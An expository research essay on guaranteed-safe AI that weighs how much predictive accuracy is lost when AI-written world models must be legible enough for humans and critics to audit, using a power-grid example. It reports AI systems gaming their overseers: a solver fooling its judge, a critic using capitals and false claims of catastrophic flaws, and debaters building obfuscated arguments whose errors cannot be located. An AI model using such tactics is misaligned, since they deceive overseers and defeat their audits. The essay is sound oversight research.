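# The accuracy cost of requiring legible structure in AI-written world models

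## What guaranteed-safe AI asks of a world model, and what may be lost

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system may act only after a separate program has proved that its actions obey a stated safety rule, or has put an upper limit on the chance that they break it. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. They want developers to be able to put a number on an AI system's risk of failure, as civil engineers can for bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade; with better theory, the figure fell below 0.4% per decade. They argue that testing an AI system before release cannot give that kind of number, because nobody can test every situation the system will meet.

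Every such proof relies on a mathematical model of the world. Engineers can write the model for an aircraft controller themselves. For a system that deals with millions of people, an AI would probably have to write the model, and people would then need some way to check it. But a model built from parts that people can follow, and so check, may predict less accurately than a neural network that nobody can follow.

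### The three components, on a power grid

Great Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries to its grid, too many for traditional central control. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes SAGEflex, a project to coordinate these devices with learned controllers. It reports that grid operators have so far kept such controllers out because they lack safety guarantees. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds the project.

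Suppose a controller proposes, at five in the afternoon, to delay charging 20,000 cars until midnight. The world model describes mathematically what would happen: how much current each line would carry, how far the grid's frequency would drift, and how many drivers would override the delay. The safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, for instance that the chance of any line overloading before morning stays below one in ten thousand. The verifier uses the proposal, the model and the specification to compute an upper bound on that chance. The delay goes ahead if the bound is below the limit; otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over. A verifier can also approve a controller in advance for every situation the model covers, which removes the need to check each proposal.

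The one-in-ten-thousand limit has a precedent in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the ARIA programme. In its sample specification, the controller may have at most a 10⁻⁴ probability of harming someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing.

In the formal version, a world model is a function *m* : *S* × *A* → P(Δ(*O* × *S*)). Given a state of the world from *S* and an action from *A*, it returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the sensors will observe (*O*). A single distribution would be enough for something like tomorrow's wind, whose odds are fairly well known. The set also lets the model represent cases where the odds are unknown, such as how a new electricity tariff will affect people's habits, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The specification assigns each pair of controller and world model a value between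 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates.

This definition doesn't require *m* to be readable, so an enormous neural network would qualify. Readability matters because the proof holds only for the world as *m* describes it. If *m* leaves out the fact that drivers override delays on frosty evenings, the line overloads despite a valid proof. Somebody therefore needs grounds for trusting *m*, and Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that it "ideally should be interpretable and understandable".

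### Who writes the model, and who has to be trusted

Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft and self-driving cars, and scientists have done so for epidemics and particle collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing models by hand probably gives the best understanding of their assumptions and of where those assumptions stop holding. But they doubt that handwritten models can be accurate enough where an AI system interacts directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. For a power grid, textbooks cover the physics of the wires but not how several million households will respond when the price drops at two in the morning.

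Dalrymple gives a more general reason, citing the essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that the world is endlessly complex and that designers should build in only the methods for finding that complexity. Dalrymple concludes that people should set the general form of the modelling language (such as differential equations), while AI "copilots" and human experts fill in the content together and people review every change. The languages described in ARIA's *funded projects* are therefore meant for teams of humans "and, later, AI systems".

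Large language models can write world models as probabilistic programs, which are programs that include random choices. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that these may be "interpretable by default", since the language models learned to code from human programmers. That seems optimistic, because sensible variable names help much less in a program of three hundred thousand lines than in one of three hundred.

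The controller can be opaque under this arrangement, because the proof covers it. An untrusted AI can write the proof too, because a checker of a few hundred human-written lines can confirm it. But no proof can show the grid operator that the specification captures what people want, or that the model represents the households accurately. Dalrymple calls the mathematical models a "root of trust" and wants teams of humans to audit them. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann treats the problem as more urgent, because AI agents now produce formal work far faster than people can read it. As proof search grows, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and she wants tools that would let a small human team audit a much larger fleet of agents. If the AI-written world model were opaque as well, people would still be relying on something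 they can't check.

### The ladder of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels by how much safety each would provide if it could be built. The first two columns of the table follow their list, and the third describes what checking would involve.

| Level | World model | What checking would amount to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | Testing how the system behaves |
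| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Comparing its predictions with what happens |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Seeing whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated | A full audit by human domain experts |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Checking the proof, and the facts that physics alone does not supply |
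| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Checking the proof and the specification |

A probabilistic causal model lays out which quantities influence which others, and with what probabilities.

The ladder ranks world models by safety and does not measure accuracy, so a Level 1 simulator might well predict better than anything above it. Level 5 ranks highest, but it covers only what holds in every possible world, which includes hardly anything a grid operator cares about.

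Human review begins at Level 2, where people only need to check whether the theories they already believe get a fair share of the probability. Level 3 requires a full audit. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, programs written by language models could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly someone audits them. The same program can therefore move up a level simply because experts have read it, even if its predictions stay the same, so it matters a great deal whether they can read it.

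The description of Level 3 mentions only human experts. For all but the smallest models, they would want help from critics, which are people or AI systems whose task is to find errors in a world model and show them to a judge. Ammann asks for something similar, auditing tools that bring up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Critics can fail too, and the most worrying case is an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate.

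Different parts of one system can be modeled at different levels. The grid model might reach Level 4 for the wires but only Level 2 or 3 for the customers. Even at Level 4, somebody has to supply the facts that can't be deduced from physics alone. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a molecule's toxicity, which depends on details of human cells. The number of cars charging tonight is another such fact.

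### Legible structure

Words like "interpretable" and "auditable" are broad. Dalrymple and colleagues mention one concrete test, which is whether a theory can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error. Passing it would show that people can read the model. An audit also needs legible structure, which means that the model is divided into parts with stated meanings and stated connections, and that someone can check each part and connection without re-deriving the whole.

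For the parts to have stated meanings, each block of the grid model has to represent something identifiable, such as heat pumps, and output a quantity such as the kilowatts they draw, rather than an unlabeled latent variable. Stated connections let a reader see that outdoor temperature enters the model only through heating demand, and object that cold also slows the charging of car batteries. Local checks are possible when an engineer with a year of heat-pump readings can test the heat-pump block alone and get a result that holds whatever the other blocks contain.

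Local checking is the hard requirement to meet. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a podcast interview with two of the 2024 paper's authors, Ammann describes a model that different experts inspect one component at a time, each judging whether the component fits current science and properly accounts for what is unknown. A model can have clearly labelled parts and still not allow this kind of checking. Suppose someone tunes the heat-pump and car blocks together to match total demand, leaving the heat-pump block 50 megawatts too high and the car block 50 megawatts too low. The total is right, but an expert who corrects only one block makes the forecast worse.

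Legible structure also differs from a readable explanation added to an opaque model afterwards, because the expert reads the same structure that the verifier uses. An explanation added afterwards is separate from the network that makes the predictions, and may not match it. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) argues that such explanations can work for most inputs but fail in the rare cases that matter most for safety. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds that interpretable replacement networks, which researchers build to stand in for opaque ones, are also fragile, and that an adversary could exploit this to make an interpretation misleading.

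Legibility improves the chance of finding a world model's errors, but it does not make the model correct. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that readable internal variables are not enough unless designers combine them with control theory or formal verification. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) adds that a guarantee about a learned model's internal structure "constrains what the model is, not how wrong any particular prediction may be".

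*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes an intermediate design, in which agents learn a predictive model and build a symbolic abstraction alongside it for a verifier to use. The proposal draws on earlier work in which researchers could measure the error that abstraction introduces. If the verifier reasons only about the abstraction, the guarantee depends on that abstraction, and the error it adds directly measures the accuracy lost by requiring legibility.

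### What the 2024 paper concedes

Dalrymple and colleagues name high predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges for world models that language models write as programs. They add in a footnote that a more abstract description of the world can make specifications easier to express and proofs easier to find, with some loss of accuracy.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "dubious to presuppose" that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, especially since such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. It concedes that in some cases there may therefore be "a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and predictive accuracy". To get around this, it proposes a nondeterministic model that lists a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, all of which the verifier must check.

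*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates why some knowledge is hard to write out. A physicist can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother. The document also says that verifiable world models "remain challenging to construct".

The 2024 paper also gives two arguments for optimism. The first is that a world model may be much simpler than a controller that performs well in that world, as the rules of chess are simpler than skill at chess. But people invented the rules of chess. Nobody wrote rules for how households use electricity, and a good model of that use could be as complicated as the controller. The paper leaves this as an empirical question to settle domain by domain. The second argument is that any AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably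 must live in a world that permits accurate prediction, so accurate world models must be possible. Even if this is right, the accurate model might exist only inside a neural network, so the argument doesn't show that a legible one is possible.

### Three forms of the cost

Suppose the best opaque model predicts the evening load on a 100-megawatt substation to within 3 megawatts, while the best legible model of the same size predicts it only to within 6. This drop in accuracy at a given model size is the simplest form of the loss from requiring legibility.

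The AI that writes the legible model might recover those 3 megawatts by sorting households into 400 kinds instead of 40, each with its own block. The forecast would then match the neural network's, but the model would be larger, with ten times as many household blocks for the auditors to check.

Or it might leave the model small and admit the error, giving the load as a band of 6 megawatts either side of the central forecast. The model is then correct but less precise, and the verifier can approve a plan only if the central forecast is 94 megawatts or less. The opaque model's narrower band would have allowed 97, if someone could vouch for it. In the extreme case, the verifier can't approve anything. On the podcast, Ammann imagines screening requests to synthesise substances with a very simple toxicity model, whose uncertainty is so great that the result is always to make nothing. She calls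 that result "not satisfying".

Model comparisons have to include all three, since a designer can trade one for another. Comparing only average error leaves out the extra blocks and the wider bands. It can also hide how badly a model does in the worst case, which is what an operator most needs to know. *Reduced-Order Models* says that whoever accepts a model into a control loop is "underwriting its worst case, not its average case".

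### The question

The accuracy cost is the predictive accuracy lost by using the best known legible model instead of the best opaque model given the same data and computing budget. Both have to predict the quantities in the safety specification, such as line loads. A perfect model is no use as a baseline because nobody has one, and neither is an older hand-written model, because the legible model may beat it easily. Results from other kinds of system are only loosely relevant. For example, *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* reports a 4.0% performance cost for building in structure, but it studies a language model, not a model of a physical or social system.

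A gap measured today may be a fact about the system, or may only mean that nobody has yet searched hard enough for a good legible model. AI systems that write such models are a new way of searching. The open questions are how large the gap is where people have measured it, and whether a gap of that size would leave guaranteed-safe AI too inaccurate, too bulky to audit or too cautious to compete with systems built without its guarantees.

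## Theory of auditing: how critics use structure and how entanglement defeats them

The people who approve a large world model can't check all of it, so legible structure helps only if someone can learn something about the whole by checking a small piece. The usual theory of how that could work starts with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems on a debate game. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judges which one gave the most true and useful information. The debaters break a large claim into smaller ones until they reach one that the judge can settle directly. In an audit, the AI that wrote the world model defends it and a critic attacks it.

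### From the whole model to one part

In the grid model, the author has stated what each block represents and how the blocks connect. A critic notices that the forecasts run low on cold evenings and attributes the error to the heat-pump block's assumption that pumps work as efficiently below freezing as above it. The author cites a manufacturer's data sheet. The critic replies that the sheet describes a pump that few British homes have. The judge then has to look up which pumps people have bought, but doesn't have to check the rest of the model.

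*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same descent in code review. The dispute starts with a large change to a program, narrows to one function and then to one library call, and ends with the question of which version of the library is running.

The author had stated what the heat-pump block should output, so the critic could blame that block. The author had also stated that temperature affects the total only through heating, so the judge could ignore the other blocks. If a critic can always tell which half of a model contains the fault, it can narrow 200 parts to one in at most eight halvings.

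### Two hundred parts

Suppose the model has 200 parts, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so there is about an 87% chance that at least one is wrong. If exactly one part is wrong, an auditor who checks 20 parts at random has a 10% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, she would have to check 190. If a critic who knows where the flaw is points it out, she only has to check that part.

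This arithmetic assumes that every fault sits inside a single part. If every pair of parts may interact, there are also 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 connections to check. At an hour per check, one person could check the parts in five weeks, but the connections would take about ten years. If each part touches only three others, there are 300 connections, which would take less than eight weeks. If faults can also arise from three parts interacting, there are 1.3 million groups of three to check.

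Making the parts more reliable is of limited help. For a 200-part model to have only a 10% chance of containing any fault, each part must be wrong less than once in 1,900 times. If the faults can be in any of the 19,900 connections between parts, each connection must be wrong less than about once in 190,000 times.

So a critic is most useful for models that nobody could check by brute force. But those are also the models in which a critic is most likely to detect an error without being able to locate it.

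### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates between people on physics problems, with judges who knew less physics than the debaters. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and they had no fix for it.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two primes. Quick tests can show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who claims it has no factors splits the claim in two, saying that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false but cannot say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each half, and the honest debater still cannot identify the false part.

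Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool anyone for long, because the argument looks so odd, but the physics arguments looked normal. To build an argument like those, the debater starts with an answer to defend, true or not, and picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The claim has to be something an honest person might say, and substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then repeats the step on the new claims. In a version with formal logic, two rounds produce four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Even the debater doesn't know where the error is, and more rounds make the chance that any given claim is false as small as the debater likes.

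The judge has trouble telling a dishonest argument from a long, correct one. The correct argument also has many steps, and a few errors could also make it wrong. In both cases one debater claims that the chance of an error is small enough to ignore, and the other claims that it isn't. Any step the judge checks will be right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one. An experienced physicist may feel that one of the arguments approaches the problem strangely, but that feeling comes from having solved hundreds of problems and is hard to convey in a debate. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

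An entangled world model can put everyone in this position even when nobody is dishonest. Say the grid forecasts were 8 megawatts low on six evenings last January, and everyone agrees that the model is wrong. Its author tuned the blocks together, and each block fits its own data to within its stated error, so the critic can only say that the fault is somewhere among the 19,900 connections. The author can truthfully answer that a critic could say this about any large model. Climate scientists have similar trouble tracing errors in their models. The problem would be worse if training rewarded an AI for getting its models past auditors, because the models that passed would be the ones with faults that nobody can locate.

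World models have one advantage over physics arguments in that an engineer can test a part against measurements instead of arguing about it, but entanglement removes that advantage.

One possible solution is to require the author to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. Brown-Cohen and two co-authors proposed a debate protocol of this kind in 2024. For a program, this means documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance. The drawback, explained in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), is that the human-judgeable form of a computation can be too long for an AI to produce even when the form the AI uses is quite short.

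### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a different route and change who has to find the flaw. Their game has a prover, which defends an answer, and an estimator, which only assigns probabilities. It goes as follows:

1. The prover states whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives its probability.
2. The prover splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
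4. The prover picks one subclaim whose probability it says is too high or too low.
5. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, through *d* levels, until a human judges the last one directly.

Each round compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. The prover gains if the two differ in the direction it named and loses if they differ in the opposite direction. The stakes grow with every round.

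Suppose the prover has hidden one false subclaim among 20 and doesn't know which it is. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false and that each has a 5% chance of being it. The estimator is then certain that the overall claim is false, even though it rates every subclaim as 95% likely to be true. To gain anything, the prover must point to a probability that is badly off. It can only guess, and it will usually pick a true subclaim, where the estimator is off by 5 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to a quarter of a percentage point. So when nobody can find the flaw, the prover loses, rather than the honest side as in the older game.

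The main theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. For completeness, if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its way of splitting the problem is stable, with a stability number ρ, then on nearly all questions an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. For soundness, given any prover, honest or not, some estimator can hold the prover's expected payoff to at most *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *p* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small error. Lying therefore lowers the payoff, and the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover.

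"Moderately" holds only if *q*, the number of subclaims per split, is small. The estimator has to cover all 2^*q* combinations of answers, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to *q* · 2^(3*q*). With six subclaims per split, the exponential factor is about 262,000. If the author of the 200-part model put all 200 parts into a single split, that factor would have 181 digits. The model therefore has to be organized as a tree. For example, three levels of six-way splits cover 216 parts.

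### Whether an entangled model can be stable

A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. Small doubts about the subclaims then produce only small doubts about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. With 300 studies, 200 are favourable, and removing the majority requires overturning 50 of them. If those 50 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4.

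The first preprint of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem, about finding hidden errors in arguments, was wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 revision has the corrected version.

Suppose a substation has a limit of 100 megawatts and the model has 200 household blocks, each of which can understate the load by at most 1 megawatt. If the forecast is 80 megawatts, at least 20 blocks must be wrong to overload the substation, so ρ is 200/20 = 10. If the forecast is 99 megawatts, one wrong block can be enough, so ρ is 200.

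Now suppose the blocks interact. More demand from one group of households raises the price, which changes what all the others do, so an error in any one block can move the total by 20 megawatts. Even with a forecast of 80, ρ is back at 200, so entanglement has used up the safety margin. The operator could restore stability by requiring a bigger margin, but the verifier would then reject safe plans.

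A better remedy, if the author can find it, is a stable way of splitting the problem. The theorem needs only one, and training should push the prover towards it. If the author puts the response to price into its own part, then either that part or 20 household blocks must be wrong, and ρ falls to 11. Each further feedback that could overturn the forecast by itself adds one to ρ. A system with a handful of such feedbacks could comfortably meet the condition, but one with hundreds probably couldn't unless somebody discovered new concepts that grouped them together.

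Training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal. In the tree of 216 parts, if any wrong subclaim ruins the claim above it, ρ is 6 and the number of debates is about 6³, or 216, so debate saves nothing over checking every part. If it takes three wrong subclaims out of six to ruin the claim above, ρ is 2 and the number falls to about 2³, or 8.

An unstable model would fail this audit even if it were correct. The theorem requires stability only for completeness, so a dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable split. In theory, then, entanglement doesn't make the audit unsafe, but it does hurt competitiveness, since an accurate model that can't pass the audit is no help to a grid operator.

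Two limits make this guarantee less reassuring. It holds on average over many questions, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not prove that the judge can tell who is right on each one. This matters for a specification that allows one overload in 10,000 evenings, because an average can hide such rare cases. The prover also has to know the answer to every subclaim, and an AI that learned to predict household demand from data and has no reasons to give may not know them.

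They also suggest that it may be possible to separate claims that depend on exact steps from claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. Debaters would have to prove the exact claims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and would debate only the others. This division suits guaranteed-safe AI, which needs a verifier anyway. The proof checker could handle the physics of the wires, while the debaters handle the behaviour of drivers.

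### What happens when people train debaters

The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but nobody can run the procedure that constructs it because every step uses the true answers. Training has to find the estimator some other way.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried it with a language model of about one billion parameters in both roles. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages of up to several thousand words, with larger commercial models in place of the human judge. Training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the game rewards in theory and what models can learn from this kind of training, and they deny that scale alone explains the failure. That is hard to establish with models this small,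 especially since the untrained estimator sometimes didn't produce a valid probability.

A simpler form of debate has done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Brown-Cohen and Kenton report work at Google DeepMind in which one model solves a competition mathematics problem, a second criticises the solution, and a third judges whether it is correct. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With the critic, accuracy rose higher and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers.

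But the critic learned to fool the judge too, by writing in bold and capitals and claiming that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to limit the length of its visible output because accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit. They acknowledge that the limit may also exclude some real criticisms. This is a serious concern for an entangled model, because a fault that involves five blocks takes more room to explain than a wrong sign in an equation.

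The judge's ability also matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for an answer, on tasks in code, logic and mathematics. Debate gave better results when the judge was above a certain level of capability. All of these experiments used tasks with known answers. Someone auditing the grid model would have far more to read than a competition problem, and no known answers about next winter to check against.

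### Learning a readable hypothesis

The debates above start with a finished model or answer. Christiano had earlier proposed building readability into the learning itself, under the name "learning the prior". Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version. Instead of fitting a neural network to the data, the system searches for a hypothesis *z*, written for people, that maximises

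log Prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The first term measures how plausible people find the hypothesis. The second adds up how well people can predict each known answer *y* from its input *x* if they accept the hypothesis. Other models learn to imitate these human judgements, because no person could make millions of them. People then use the best hypothesis to label new cases, and a final model learns to imitate those labels.

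In Barnes's example, every husky in the training photographs stands on snow. A neural network may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of the picture mean "husky". People find it much more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Both hypotheses fit the training data equally well, but only the second works for huskies on grass. In this case, requiring readability makes predictions more accurate when conditions change. A grid model trained on mild winters could benefit in the same way.

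Barnes was less confident about ordinary conditions. Dog breeds are hard to describe in words, and people may identify them less accurately from a written list of features than by unconscious pattern recognition after seeing some examples. A text containing everything a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long, and for something like protein folding it isn't clear that people could follow the text at all. This is the same worry about accuracy cost, raised some years before the term "guaranteed-safe AI" existed. If the hypothesis is too long to read, people need help from something like debate to use it, which brings back the obfuscated arguments problem.

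Her alternative is a hybrid, a neural network with notes on what its parts do. One note might state that neuron 327 detects dog ears. Nobody then has to describe an ear pixel by pixel, and a person can still object if the "husky" output responds to snow but not to ears or fur. The risk is that someone could label the snow detector a husky detector, and the network would do just as well on the training photographs. The method relies on people noticing that the label doesn't fit the way the network is wired.

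### How much structure an audit needs

The hybrid suggests that a model can be audited even if some of its blocks have no legible structure inside. The heat-pump block could itself be a small neural network, provided that engineers can still test its output separately. How the blocks fit together matters more. The number of connections has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of blocks, as it does when each block connects to three others, rather than with its square. The safety conclusion also has to hold when several blocks are wrong, which requires either a wide margin or a way of dividing the system that keeps each of its strongest feedbacks within a block of its own.

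Structure is necessary for auditing any model too big to read, but it isn't sufficient, because even a model with all of this can pass an audit and be wrong. The judge can't check a part that the author left off the list. If no block covers the drivers who override delays, a critic has to think of them unprompted, and a critic trained on the same data as the author may well miss them too. The critic must also be good enough to find the flaw, and the judge good enough not to be swayed by emphasis such as capital letters.

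Leaving out connections can also make the model less accurate. An author who keeps 300 of the 19,900 possible connections sets the other 19,600 to zero. The model loses almost no accuracy if those interactions are weak, but if they are strong, it is easy to audit because it leaves out much of how the system works.

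## Mathematical results on when structure costs accuracy

The accuracy a model loses by leaving out connections also depends on how much data the author has for estimating them. With little data, a model that leaves out 19,600 connections can predict better than one that includes them all. Statistical learning theory explains why by splitting a model's error into two parts.

### Approximation error and estimation error

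Researchers report conflicting results on whether interpretability reduces accuracy, and they have never agreed on what the word means. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) avoid this problem by leaving the term undefined. They suppose that some models in a class of candidates have been marked as interpretable, and ask what changes if a learning algorithm may choose only from those. Much of the analysis requires only that the marked models be a subset of the class, so it also covers a rule that admits only models with legible structure.

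The algorithm picks the model in a permitted class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. That model's error rate on new cases is the sum of an approximation error and an estimation error. The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class, which the algorithm would approach with unlimited data. The estimation error is the additional error from picking a worse model because the training sample is limited.

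Restricting the class can never reduce the approximation error, because the best marked model is also in the full class. It can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller class gives the algorithm fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data. Dziugaite and her co-authors bound the estimation error using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases on which a class can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The bound is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of training cases, so a hundred times more data cuts it to about a tenth.

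Suppose the task is to predict whether a substation will overload. The best opaque model in its class is wrong on 2% of evenings and the best legible one on 5%. Fitting the models to 300 evenings of data adds 8 percentage points to the opaque model's error and 1 point to the legible model's.

| Training data | Opaque model's error | Legible model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 evenings | 2 + 8 = 10% | 5 + 1 = 6% |
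| 30,000 evenings | 2 + 0.8 = 2.8% | 5 + 0.1 = 5.1% |

So the legible model is more accurate when data are scarce and less accurate when they are plentiful. With other numbers, the two models could be equally accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur, which explains how both groups of researchers could be reporting honest results.

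A single grid can have both kinds of problem. Its operator has data on millions of ordinary evenings if she pools the records of many substations, but on only a few evenings of extreme frost. Structure is more likely to reduce accuracy on the ordinary evenings. It is more likely to help on the extreme ones, which the safety specification is mostly about, provided the structure is right.

The assumption that the marking happens without looking at the training data doesn't fit auditing very well, because experts auditing a grid model will have seen last winter's loads and will judge the model partly by them. Dziugaite and her co-authors leave that case as an open problem.

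### A missing interaction

A model with two inputs is enough to show where approximation error comes from. Let *y* be the number of megawatts by which a substation's load is above or below its average. Let *x*₁ be +1 on frosty evenings and −1 on mild ones, and let *x*₂ be +1 when electricity is cheap and −1 when it isn't. Suppose the true rule is

*y* = *a*·*x*₁ + *b*·*x*₂ + *c*·*x*₁·*x*₂.

The last term is an interaction, meaning the effect of one input depends on the other. With *a* = 4, *b* = 3 and *c* = 2, cheap electricity adds 10 megawatts on a frosty evening but only 2 on a mild one.

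Now suppose the legible model has one block for weather and one for price, and may only add their outputs. Since each input takes just two values, every such model has the form *k* + *β*·*x*₁ + *γ*·*x*₂. Assume that the inputs are independent and that each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Then *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁·*x*₂ all average zero, their squares all equal 1, and the product of any two of them also averages zero. When we square the model's error and take the average, the cross terms therefore vanish and leave

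*k*² + (*a* − *β*)² + (*b* − *γ*)² + *c*².

The author can bring the first three terms to zero by setting *k* = 0, *β* = *a* and *γ* = *b*, but no choice gets rid of *c*². By the same reasoning the variance of *y* is *a*² + *b*² + *c*². The best additive model therefore explains a share of

(*a*² + *b*²) / (*a*² + *b*² + *c*²)

of the variance, which is 25/29 here, or 86%. If *a* and *b* were both zero, it would explain nothing at all, even though the load follows an exact rule.

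| Evening | True load vs. average (MW) | Additive forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Frosty, cheap | +9 | +7 |
| Frosty, normal price | −1 | +1 |
| Mild, cheap | −3 | −1 |
| Mild, normal price | −5 | −7 |

The forecast is wrong by 2 megawatts every evening, and it is too low on frosty evenings with cheap electricity, when the load is highest and the lines are most likely to overload.

The formula depends on the inputs being independent. If electricity had been cheap on every frosty evening and on no mild ones, *x*₁·*x*₂ would always have been 1, and the additive model would have fitted the past data perfectly. It would fail as soon as a controller began changing prices for reasons unrelated to the weather. An opaque model trained on the same records would have the same problem, because nothing in them distinguishes the interaction from a constant.

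Adding the interaction term restores full accuracy, and the model is still readable because the term just means that cheap electricity matters more in a frost. This becomes harder with more inputs, since 100 inputs have 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples. In a comparison of methods, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that adding polynomial terms to linear models made them more accurate but greatly increased the number of terms.

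Estimating those terms also requires data. Suppose random variation in the load has a variance of 1, and the pairwise interactions together contribute another 0.1. In ordinary least-squares regression, each extra coefficient adds an estimation error of about 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of evenings. Including all 4,950 pairs therefore adds about 4,950/*n*, and it improves accuracy only when this is below 0.1. That takes about 50,000 evenings, or 137 years of records from one substation. If an engineer already knows which 30 pairs matter, 300 evenings are enough. Methods that search the data for a few strong interactions need a number of evenings between these two, and they work only if most of the interactions are weak.

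This is the best statistical argument I can make for letting an AI write the structure, because an AI that knows some engineering could supply the list of 30.

 An opaque model has to discover the list from the data.

### Legible models that are hard to find

Sometimes an accurate legible model exists but nobody can find it in a reasonable time. Dziugaite and her co-authors borrow an example from computer science, in which a rule predicts an event if every condition in at least one of three lists holds. A rule for predicting overloads might include the list "frost, cheap electricity, and a weekday". People can easily read such a rule, but no efficient algorithm can reliably learn rules of this form from data unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

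The problem becomes easy if the answer may take another form. Any rule of this kind can be rewritten as an equivalent list of requirements, each met when at least one of three conditions holds, and an efficient algorithm can learn that list. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, though, there are 8 million possible requirements, and the list may include a great many of them. Learning it also takes more data, because the bound on the number of examples grows with the cube of the number of inputs, but only in proportion to that number for the readable form.

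In this example the legible class has zero approximation error, so the only obstacle is the computation needed to find an accurate legible model. Requiring legibility still reduces accuracy for a grid operator, who has to compare the best models found with a given amount of computing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes a milder case, in which a method that searches for compact decision trees produced much sparser trees than the usual method but took up to a hundred times as long. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and an AI that guesses plausible rules from its knowledge of power grids may do far better than a blind search.

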